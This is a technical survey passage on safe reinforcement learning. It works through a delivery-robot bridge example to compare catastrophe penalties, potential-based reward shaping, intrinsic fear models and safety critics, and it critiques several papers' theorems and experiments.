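At $p = 10^{-9}$, $r$ must exceed a billion, and then the variance exceeds a billion too. A policy-gradient learner would have trouble estimating its average return, let alone the gradient. Subtracting a baseline, the usual way to reduce this noise, does not solve the problem because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate.

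The rule that $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$ covers bad cases but can require a larger penalty than a particular task needs. If the robot's rewards are divided by 10 to fit the range the rule assumes, the break-even penalty is 199, well below $1/p = 1{,}000$, because the two routes differ by only 0.2. How hard it is to tell the road from the bridge depends on $\Delta/\sigma$, not on variance alone. Dividing every reward by 1,000 would divide the variance by a million but leave $\Delta/\sigma$ unchanged. This ratio supports the other part of the argument, that a learner needs on the order of $1/p$ episodes.

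That requirement applies to a learner that encounters accidents at their natural rate. In a simulator that makes the robot fall in one crossing in ten and weights the results, as described earlier, the road's advantage at $C = 10{,}000$ reaches two standard errors after about 70 crossings instead of 6,240. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead moved safety outside the learned part of the system. A learned policy picks the car's desired speed, its position in the lane and which cars to give way to. An unlearned planner then finds a path that fits these choices without leaving the road or coming too close to another car. They tested the design on a simulated merge with proprietary software and call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment.

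### A penalty that works for any task reward

To calculate the break-even penalty, the designer must know the reward from each route. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a penalty large enough for any task rewards within a given range. In their setting, rewards are not discounted, every episode ends in a safe or an unsafe terminal state, and a policy counts as safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe one. The penalty depends on two properties of the environment.

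The first is controllability, $\kappa$, which measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For each pair of different policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most, and record that difference. Controllability is the smallest such difference over all pairs. In a deterministic task where a safe goal is within reach, $\kappa$ is usually 1, and it shrinks towards 0 as chance takes over. The second property is the diameter, $D$, the longest expected time to reach a terminal state from any starting state under any policy that eventually reaches one. If rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the Minmax penalty is

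$$\bar R = \min\Big\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}.$$

This has the same form as the break-even formula. The numerator is the most task reward an agent could gain by taking a risk, and the denominator is the smallest difference in risk between two policies.

The robot makes one decision, so $D = 1$. Its two policies end safely with probability 0.999 and 1, so $\kappa = 0.001$. With rewards from 0 to 10, the formula gives $\bar R = -10 \times 1/0.001 = -10{,}000$. In the worst case, a safe bridge crossing earns a reward of 10 and the road earns 0. The two policies then have equal expected reward when $9.99 - 0.001C = 0$, or $C = 9{,}990$. The formula's penalty is therefore slightly larger than the worst case requires, and about five times larger than the robot's actual rewards require.

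According to the paper's main theorem, whatever the task rewards are, the best policy is safe if the reward for unsafe states is below $\bar R$ and unsafe if it is above $\bar R$. The second half is too strong. Suppose the road gives a reward of 10 and the bridge 8. If the reward for a fall is 0, the bridge is worth 7.992, so the best policy takes the road even though 0 is far above the threshold of −10,000. A weaker claim, that above the threshold some set of task rewards would make the best policy unsafe, also fails just above it. If a fall has a reward of −9,995, the bridge is worth at most $9.99 - 9.995 = -0.005$, while the road is never worth less than 0.

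The definition of controllability is also a problem. If the designer adds a second road as safe as the first, two different policies have the same failure probability, so $\kappa = 0$. The formula then no longer gives a penalty, even though the bridge is no harder to avoid.

On a later poster with the same title, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) replaced the claim of an exact threshold with a lower and an upper bound for the Minmax penalty. They also stated that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) describe the method as a simple algorithm with no extra settings to tune, and they do not claim an exact bound in the abstract.

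The algorithm tracks the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated so far. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward seen so far if that is smaller. This penalty stands in for $(R_{\min} - R_{\max})D$ but leaves out the division by $\kappa$. The omission makes no difference in a deterministic task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that in a stochastic task, the penalty still grows because each accident lowers the agent's value estimates.

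On the bridge, the robot's value estimates range from 0 to about 10, so the penalty is about 10 and the bridge is worth 9.98. An occasional fall lowers the estimates briefly, but not below zero, so the penalty stays near 10, far short of the 1,990 needed.

The experiments used hazards that agents hit often. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal near a patch of lava, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. Fixed penalties near 0 produced unsafe policies, and those near 5 slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew as the researchers made the agent's movements more random.

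The researchers ran a harder test in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The agent had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode. They added their penalty to a standard policy-gradient method and compared it with the unmodified method and with two methods that limit average cost, using a cost limit of 0. Over ten runs, the penalised agent collided far less often than the others and still learned to reach the goal, though its returns were lower. When collisions no longer ended the episode, it still had fewer violations during training but struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The results are good evidence that the automatic penalty works better than the small default one in tasks with frequent accidents, but none of the tasks had an accident as rare as the robot's.

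### When the crash is certain

A much smaller penalty is enough if the only danger is a crash that becomes unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. The paper calls a state irrecoverable if every possible sequence of actions from it leads to a violation, and assumes a violation follows within $H^*$ steps of entering such a state. The environment is deterministic, and after a violation the agent receives $-C$ at every step forever.

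An agent that takes an unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps before the penalties start. An agent that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ at every step. Multiplying both discounted totals by $1-\gamma$ to simplify them shows that the safe action is always better if

$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*} C < r_{\min},$$

which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

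With rewards from 0 to 10, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 10$, this gives $C > 1.06$ per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 106 at the crash. The agent can collect at most 96 in discounted reward over its last ten steps, and a penalty of 106 ten steps away is worth 96 now, which cancels the gain. If the crash could come 100 steps later, the single penalty would have to be about 1,730, because the penalty is discounted more and the agent has longer to collect rewards.

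The bound does not apply to the bridge, where no step makes a fall certain. A single penalty of 106 would lower the value of crossing by about 0.1. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments in an appendix, but it cannot work as written. It requires both $q\gamma^H > p$ and $q \le p$, where $p$ is the failure probability at which an action counts as unsafe and $q$ is the least chance that an unsafe action leads to a violation within $H$ steps. These conditions cannot both hold because $\gamma$ is below 1. The sketch allows the safe action to have a risk just under $p$ and the unsafe one a risk of exactly $p$, and no fixed penalty can reliably separate two actions with almost the same risk.

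Their algorithm sets $C$ from the rewards seen so far and trains the agent partly on ten-step predictions from learned models. In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, it earned returns similar to or better than those of several methods without a learned model, with far fewer violations.

### The case against very large penalties

Even if every sufficiently large penalty is safe, an enormous one slows learning. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty $C$ by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower gains in reward. An agent that is still learning has accidents in places that a skilled agent could pass through safely, and a heavy penalty teaches it to avoid those places.

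Very large penalties can also destabilise a neural network. Most of the robot's prediction errors are around 1 or 2, but a fall at $C = 1{,}000{,}000$ produces an error of a million. If training minimises squared error, that one error counts as much as hundreds of billions of ordinary ones, and the update can disturb all the network's other estimates, including those for the road.

A third problem is that the agent may stop doing its job. Suppose the robot can also stay at the depot for a reward of 0, and the road has a failure probability of one in 100,000, which the designer accepts. With $C = 1{,}000{,}000$, the expected reward for taking the road is about $8 - 10 = -2$, so the robot stays at the depot. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in methods that adjust the weight on safety during training or alternate between improving safety and raising reward. When the safety requirement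 is strict, these methods either violate it or meet it with extremely low task performance.

The designer should still set the penalty above the exact break-even value. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that safe and unsafe actions have equal value at break-even, so a policy that always fails scores as well as one that is always safe. With a high enough penalty, every optimal policy is safe. For the robot, a penalty a few times the break-even value gives most of the statistical benefit, as the table shows, without the enormous errors. Choosing this penalty requires a rough estimate of the failure probability. If the bridge actually fails once in 10,000 crossings, break-even rises to 19,990, and a penalty of 10,000 is too small.

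Another response is to penalise only the episodes that exceed a cost limit, which Jiang, Mai and colleagues do by adding the cost accumulated so far to the agent's state. A robot could then spend a few seconds near the edge of a riverbank without penalty, and a large penalty for staying too long would not make it avoid the riverbank altogether. If the limit is zero falls, however, every fall exceeds it, so the method penalises the same episodes as an ordinary penalty.

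A large loss can affect even an agent that has never experienced one, if the agent starts out believing that the loss is possible. *Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent that starts with beliefs about many possible environments and updates them from experience. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward $-L$ possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar schemes that might lead to $-L$, and it hands control to a safe mentor when its predicted value falls too low. If the delivery robot believed an untried bridge carried a 1% chance of losing 1,000, it would value the crossing at $9.9 - 10 = -0.1$ and take the road, even if it had never fallen. This caution comes from the designer's choice of initial beliefs, and 500 safe crossings could still gradually remove it.

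Sometimes a separate penalty may not be needed. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trains a simulated car with a reward at every step for driving safely, and replaces that reward with a large negative one if the car collides with something. The paper reports that the car still learned safe policies with the collision penalty set to zero and no reward after a crash. The car could learn from how the reward changed as a situation became more dangerous, before any collision.

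## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A penalty for falling has no effect on training until the robot falls. The designer may want to guide the robot sooner, for example by taking away a few points when it reaches the edge of the bridge. But extra rewards along the way can change which policy is best, as in a 1998 experiment where a simulated bicycle rode in circles because it earned points for heading towards its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping without this side effect. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward:

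$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Their theorem states that the shaped reward $r + F$ has exactly the same optimal policies as $r$ for any choice of potential.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

The potential of each state along the way enters the return twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Over an episode from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the shaping rewards add up to

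$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If terminal states have a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. Applying the same sum from any later state gives

$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

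This shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) notes that values shift this way under every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

The cancellation also prevents any policy from raising its return by looping, although single steps of a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Looping can raise the return if the agent gets a bonus for progress but loses nothing for moving back. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculated that an agent with such a bonus could earn about 2 in discounted reward by moving back and forth between two squares, roughly as much as by reaching the goal.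 None of the agents in their 20 training runs with this bonus learned the task.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without the potential-based form makes a suboptimal policy look best for some environment and some task reward. A designer who knows nothing about the environment must therefore use a potential to be sure of preserving the best policy. The only other change that is always safe is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

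In a particular task, many other additions to the reward also leave the best policy unchanged. A penalty of 500 for falling off the bridge is not potential-based, because potential-based shaping would add the same amount to a fall as to a safe crossing from the same spot. But the robot's best policy is still to take the bridge, since 500 is below the break-even penalty of 1,990. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

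A penalty of 10,000 does change the best policy, which is why the designer wants it. No potential-based reward could replace it.

### A potential at the edge of the bridge

Suppose the robot passes through one extra state, the edge of the bridge, before it crosses. The designer gives the edge a potential of −5 and every other state a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The robot loses 5 when it reaches the edge. It regains 5 when it leaves, whether it crosses safely or falls. The bridge is then worth

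$$-5 + 0.999 \times (10 + 5) + 0.001 \times (0 + 5) = 9.99,$$

exactly as before, and the road is still worth 8. A potential of −5,000,000 would give the same result. An ordinary penalty of 5 for reaching the edge, without the refund, would lower the value of the bridge to 4.99 and send the robot to the road. But it would also keep the robot off a bridge that never fails, because the penalty does not depend on the risk of falling.

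Potential-based shaping therefore cannot make an unsafe best policy safe. The underlying penalty for a fall must be large enough to make the best policy safe. With a penalty of 10,000, the bridge is worth −0.01 with or without shaping.

Once the penalty is right, a good potential can help the robot discover the danger much sooner. Ng and colleagues suggested using an approximation of each state's optimal value as its potential. With a penalty of 10,000, the optimal value is 8 at the depot and −0.01 at the edge. With these values as potentials, taking the road earns $8 - 8 = 0$, and stepping to the edge earns $-0.01 - 8 = -8.01$. The robot can detect the road's advantage of 8.01 the first time it tries each route, whereas without shaping it needs about 6,240 crossings. But the designer can calculate this potential only if she already knows how often the bridge fails. In a simulator, she could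 instead give the edge a positive potential, so that the robot tries the bridge more often early in training and falls sooner.

### A potential works like an initial estimate

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners. One starts with estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives only the task reward. If both have the same experience, they make the same updates. On the first update, for example, both have the prediction error

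$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'} Q_0(s',a') - Q_0(s,a).$$

The two potentials come from the shaping reward in the first learner and from the initial estimates in the second, so the learners' estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate, even if it sometimes explores at random. With a table of estimates, the designer can add the potential to the initial values instead of using shaping rewards.

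As a result, the caution that a potential provides wears off. Suppose a Q-learner has a learning rate of 0.1, all its estimates start at zero, and its exploratory crossings are all safe. Without shaping, its estimate for the bridge exceeds the road's value of 8 after 29 crossings. This takes 34 crossings with a potential of −5 at the edge, and 105 with a potential of −10,000. A bridge that fails once in 1,000 crossings will usually not have failed within the first 105.

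A badly chosen potential can also slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if the initial value estimates are below the true values, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. A designer who assigns low potentials to large areas to keep the agent away from danger may also keep it away from the goal.

### Terminal states, time limits and changing potentials

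The proof requires the potential to be zero in terminal states, a condition that Marek Grześ set out in 2017. Suppose the designer gives the river a potential of −2,000 and forgets to reset it to zero. The robot never leaves the river, so it never gets the 2,000 back. The bridge is now worth $9.99 - 0.001 \times 2{,}000 = 7.99$, and the best policy switches to the road. The designer may be pleased with this result, but she has added a penalty of 2,000 and must choose its size as she would for any other penalty.

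Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also require the potential to be zero in the state where a time limit ends an episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar do not set that potential to zero. Their episodes last up to 324 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to reach a terminal state eventually.

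A potential may change during training, but the agent must get back exactly what it paid. If the edge has a potential of −5 when the robot arrives and the designer revises it to −3 before the robot leaves, a refund of 3 turns the shaping into a penalty of 2. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko solved this problem in 2012 by attaching a time to each potential:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t+1) - \Phi(s,t).$$

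When the potential changes during learning, the shaping reward for leaving a state subtracts the potential that state had when the agent arrived. The optimal policies then stay the same even if the potential never settles. However, shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to choosing different initial value estimates.

### More deaths early in training

The theorem is about total returns over whole episodes, but a learning agent reacts to individual rewards long before it can estimate those totals accurately. Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied the consequences in a small grid world where a line of lava with a single gap separates the agent from its goal. Entering the lava ends the episode with a task reward of 0. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to equal −1 at the start, except in terminal states, where it is 0.

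Because the lava is terminal, an agent that steps into it goes from a negative potential to zero and receives a bonus. With a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava halfway to the goal earns about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The robot's fall from the edge earns 5 for the same reason. The shaping rewards add up to the same total over an episode whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent early in training, when it acts almost at random, may still learn from the immediate bonus.

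The researchers trained agents that could see only nearby squares, using a standard policy-gradient method and ten runs per condition. The straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training and gave no clear gain in learning speed over the plain task reward. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. The area under its learning curve was 0.27 to 0.39 higher than with the straight-line potential or the plain reward, although the weakest of these comparisons was barely significant. In a similar grid with a wall instead of lava, some agents with a narrow view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

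Adding a constant to all non-terminal potentials can remove the bonus for dying. If the constant is 1, the potential rises from 0 at the start to nearly 1 beside the goal, and the agent loses its accumulated potential when it enters the lava. It also loses its accumulated potential when it enters the goal, which weakens the signal for success.

Müller and Kudenko used such shifts to speed up learning. Their shifted potential is

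$$\Phi_b(s) = \Phi(s) + \frac{b}{\gamma - 1},$$

which adds $b$ to the reward of every non-terminal step. They choose $b$ so that moves to a higher potential raise the agent's initial estimates and other moves lower them. In a grid world with a reward only at the goal, they tried three starting values for the estimates. In each case, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

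Results were less reliable when each step had a reward of −1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and initial estimates of zero, the matching shift lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, so ending an episode brings a bonus of about 20. Episodes that ran out of time also received this bonus. Some runs learned very quickly, while others kept returning to the state where a time limit had once stopped them.

Two further tests used neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, an episode ends early only if the car succeeds, and $b = 1$ gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, an episode ends early when a balanced pole tips too far or its cart leaves the track, and performance was close to zero for every positive $b$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $b = 1$ lowers the potentials by 100 and so adds a reward of about 100 for dropping the pole, which probably explains the failure. Müller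 and Kudenko warn that the method is less suitable when the difference between terminal states matters. That difference matters a great deal in safety problems, because the goal and the catastrophe are often both terminal.

### Shaping from the agent's own estimates

A designer who cannot write down a good potential can let the agent supply one. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set the potential to the agent's current value estimate multiplied by a constant $k$:

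$$\Phi(s) = k \max_a Q(s,a).$$

The proof guarantees that the estimates converge and the best actions stay the same if $k$ lies between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is about 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In tests on 40 Atari games, the best results came at around $k = 2$, far outside that range. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six. These figures use the best of six values of $k$ for each game, with five runs per value, so they somewhat overstate the benefit.

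This potential contains only information the agent has already learned. If the robot has crossed 500 times and never fallen, it estimates a high value for the edge of the bridge, and the shaping steers it there.

Another approach starts from an arbitrary bonus and corrects it only where it would change the agent's choice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The bonus helps agents explore the game but also attracts them to risky situations, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

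One earlier method adds the bonus during the episode and cancels all of it with a penalty at the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cancelling a bonus of 1 given 999 steps earlier requires a penalty of about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored, though Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once.

ADOPS keeps separate estimates of the task value and the bonus value of each action. It reduces the bonus if it would make a worse action look at least as good as the agent's current policy, and raises the bonus if it would make a good action look worse than that policy. The total bonus can therefore depend on the agent's actions, which potential-based shaping does not allow. This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because ADOPS uses information about the particular task.

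All the tested versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the plain bonus, but only one, which phases in the corrections during training, was significantly better ($p = 0.038$, with 20 runs per method). The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policy assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that settles only on stable policies. An agent that has never seen a catastrophe does not have an accurate estimate of how much one would reduce its return, so ADOPS could raise the bonus for the action that causes one.

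### Potentials from language models

A language model can also supply the potential, and the theorem then ensures that its mistakes cannot change the best policy. Rewards that a language model writes freely have no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards lack the discount correction and may include extra terms, such as penalties for standing still. Bonuses at every step can also encourage an agent to prolong an episode.

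*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses small models that take both images and text. The model compares two images of a robot arm and picks the one closer to a goal described in words. A neural network learns a score from these choices, and the method converts the score into a potential between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, which is more than the potential the agent then loses.

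The model's judgements were poor. Its accuracy across seven tasks ranged from 48% to 75%, while always picking the same image would score 49.5%. On four of the tasks, it chose whichever image came second at least 80% of the time. Even so, agents with the potential learned at least slightly faster than agents with only the task reward. Using the learned score directly as an added reward interfered with learning in three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

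They also replaced the model with a judge of fixed accuracy on a door-opening task, with 20 runs per setting. Labels that were wrong more often than right tended to slow early learning. But agents still learned the task when every label was wrong, and eventually did better than agents without shaping, perhaps because the misleading potential made them explore more. These tasks reward an arm for moving an object and include no catastrophe, so the results show that agents can tolerate wrong labels about progress, but not how many accidents wrong labels about danger would cause during training.

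The guarantee also depends on implementation details, such as the potential given to terminal states. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current subgoal from 0 to 1. They present a proof that the best policy stays the same however wrong the scores are, and check it on a task with three states. With a potential of 1 everywhere and $\gamma = 0.9$, they report that shaping lowers the optimal value from 0.9 to 0.71. This figure equals $0.9 - 1 + 0.9^2$, so their check evidently left a potential of 1 in the terminal state. If the terminal potential were zero, the value would drop by the full starting potential, to −0.1. The best policy stayed the same in this example, but the theorem does not guarantee that when the terminal potential is nonzero.

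Their formula has another problem when the subgoal changes, because it adds $\gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$, which uses the old subgoal $g$ in both terms. Suppose the robot completes the subgoal "reach the bridge" with a score of 1 and starts on "reach the customer" with a score of 0.2. Without discounting, the formula adds 1 on arrival but subtracts only 0.2 on the next step. The remaining 0.8 is a bonus for going to the bridge, which could change the best policy. The researchers could not have seen this in their six short training runs, because they switched shaping off to avoid slow calls to the language model. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal $g'$, with $\gamma\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$, would make the terms cancel again.

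## Learned danger signals as penalties

A penalty for reaching the edge of the bridge can be much smaller than a penalty for falling, because the robot receives it on every crossing instead of once in 1,000. With an edge penalty of 2, the bridge is worth $9.99 - 2 = 7.99$, less than the 8 the robot gets from the road, so the best policy takes the road. A penalty for falling would have to exceed 1,990 to have the same effect. The edge penalty also takes effect before the robot has ever fallen. If it is 5, the robot earns only 5 on its first safe crossing, which is also less than the road's 8.

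Unlike a potential-based shaping penalty, this one is not cancelled when the robot leaves the edge, so it can change the best policy even if the bridge is safe. The best policy now depends on the danger label being correct, and in most tasks the designer cannot label every dangerous state by hand. Researchers have therefore trained models to recognise danger from past accidents and used the models' output as the penalty.

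### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues add a second neural network to a Q-learning agent. This fear model, $F(s)$, estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it happens.

When the agent reaches a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last $k_r$ states before it into a danger buffer, where $k_r$ is the fear radius. States that turn out to be further from a catastrophe go into a safe buffer. After every step, the algorithm trains the fear model on a batch drawn half from each buffer, with label 1 for danger and 0 for safety. The danger buffer keeps old accidents, which takes little memory because catastrophes are rare, so half of every batch still comes from the danger buffer long after the agent has stopped having accidents.

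The agent then learns from a modified target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s').$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The published formula leaves out $\gamma$, apparently by mistake. Lipton and colleagues raise $\lambda$ gradually from zero to its full value because this made training more stable. When an episode ends, the target is $r - \lambda$. This suits games in which every ending is a failure, but a delivery robot would need an exception for episodes that end because it reached the customer.

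Because the batches are balanced, $F$ is not the true probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the robot always crosses, the fear radius covers only the edge, and all states from safe crossings go into the safe buffer. The danger buffer then contains only edges, while the safe buffer contains depots and edges in equal numbers. A well-trained classifier gives

$$F(\text{edge}) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} = 0.67,$$

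although the chance of a fall is 0.001. A fear factor of 3 is enough to produce the penalty of 2. The score would also be 0.67 if the bridge had failed only once in a million crossings. Balanced training lets the agent learn from a handful of accidents, but it discards the information about how rare they are.

If the predicted probability of a fall were an accurate 0.001, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1,990, the same threshold as for a penalty on the fall itself. The robot would still learn faster, because it would receive a penalty of about 2 on every crossing instead of 1,990 on one crossing in 1,000.

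### What the fear costs

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much the fear penalty can reduce reward. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the best policy for the task reward is in a danger state. If the fear model is accurate, the best policy under the modified reward loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in average reward per step. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005.

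The guarantee is useful only if the best policy rarely visits danger states. The robot's best policy visits them on every trip because its task reward favours the bridge, so the designer wants the robot to give up some reward. The guarantee fits tasks where the task reward already makes a catastrophe unattractive but the agent forgets this. It does not limit the number of catastrophes.

A second theorem covers errors in the fear model. The proof bounds the classifier's error rate by $3200\,(d + \log(1/\delta))/N$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of the classifier's flexibility. At $d = 1{,}000$, the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until there are more than 3.2 million examples. The examples must also come from the states that the current policy visits. An appendix adds an error term for changes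 in the policy during training.

### Five games

Lipton and colleagues designed Adventure Seeker to show how an agent forgets. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and earns more reward the higher she is. Each move shifts her by 1% of the hill's width, plus random noise, and falling off either end is a catastrophe. An ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learner with a neural network, soon learned to avoid the edges, but with further training its policy collapsed to always moving right. Agents trained with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40 all stopped falling within 14 runs.

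In Cart Pole, the ordinary DQN eventually failed at a constant rate. Intrinsic fear did far better, but its success depended on the fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave intermediate scores of 0.1 to 0.5, which probably led the agent to correct its course earlier. The researchers chose a radius of 20.

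They also tried replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN. Replay alone evidently did not prevent the forgetting in these small tasks.

The other three tests were Atari games, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. Each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, where a ship must avoid rocks, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced deaths. In Freeway, the reward is sparse because a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road. The ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, whereas the DQN with intrinsic fear improved rapidly because the fear model gave it feedback before its first successful crossing.

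In Seaquest, a diver shoots fish and must surface for air. Intrinsic fear raised the score, but the diver died about as often as without it. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to accept deaths in return for more points. A penalty doesn't stop the agent from entering dangerous states, and when there are many fish to shoot, the points may outweigh a penalty of 0.5 per step. Deaths are common in all three Atari games, so these results are weak evidence about accidents as rare as the robot's.

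### Safety critics

A fear model needs a fixed radius, and Cart Pole shows how much depends on it. A safety critic instead learns how far back the warning should reach. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define it by a Bellman equation, which relates the value of one state to the value of the next:

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big].$$

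The cost $c(s)$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The factor $1-c(s)$ stops the sum at the first violation, where the episode ends. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the critic's value is the probability that policy $\pi$ will cause a violation at some point after taking action $a$.

Suppose a car has started a skid that will end in a crash ten steps later. The crash has a value of 1, the state before it $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, and the start of the skid $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{10}$, which is 0.60 at $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.95$ but only 0.001 at $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.5$. In navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ made the estimated risk rise more gradually near obstacles. When they raised it too far, high estimates spread so widely that they hardly distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

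In the bridge example with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the critic's value is 0.001 for going forward from the edge, 0.001 for choosing the bridge at the depot, and 0 for choosing the road. The critic therefore distinguishes the risky route from the safe one at the depot, the only place where the robot can act on the warning.

A trained network does not always spread the warning this well. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes a driving task in which a critic trained on sparse labels predicted almost no cost except at the unsafe state itself, even when the car was dangerously close to other vehicles. The paper's method learns to spread the cost of an unsafe trip over its steps and trains the critic on these smaller costs. Predicted cost then rose gradually as the car approached traffic, and the violation rate fell. There was no significant loss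 of return ($p = 0.35$), but with only three training runs per method, the test could have missed a moderate one.

### Turning predicted risk into a penalty

It is easy to collect examples of actions that led to an accident, but hard to collect examples of safe ones, because an action that has always ended well may still be dangerous. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, avoid the problem by comparing state-action pairs from unsafe trajectories with pairs drawn from all trajectories. If $y=1$ means that a pair leads to an unsafe state, their classifier estimates

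$$F(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a\,|\,y{=}1)\,p(y{=}1)}{p(s,a\,|\,y{=}1)\,p(y{=}1) + p(s,a)}.$$

Bayes' theorem then gives the risk as $p(y{=}1\,|\,s,a) = F/(1-F)$, and the agent trains on the reward minus $\lambda$ times this risk. For a robot that always crosses, going forward from the edge makes up half of the state-action pairs, both in trips with a fall and in trips without one. So $F = 0.0005/0.5005$, and the formula gives the correct risk of 0.001.

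To get this answer, the training algorithm must weight the unsafe examples by $p(y{=}1)$, the overall frequency of unsafe trajectories. The published algorithm does not specify how to estimate this frequency, and it stores only the last state-action pair before each violation. If the algorithm drew equal numbers of unsafe and ordinary pairs, $F$ at the edge would reach its upper limit of 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 1.

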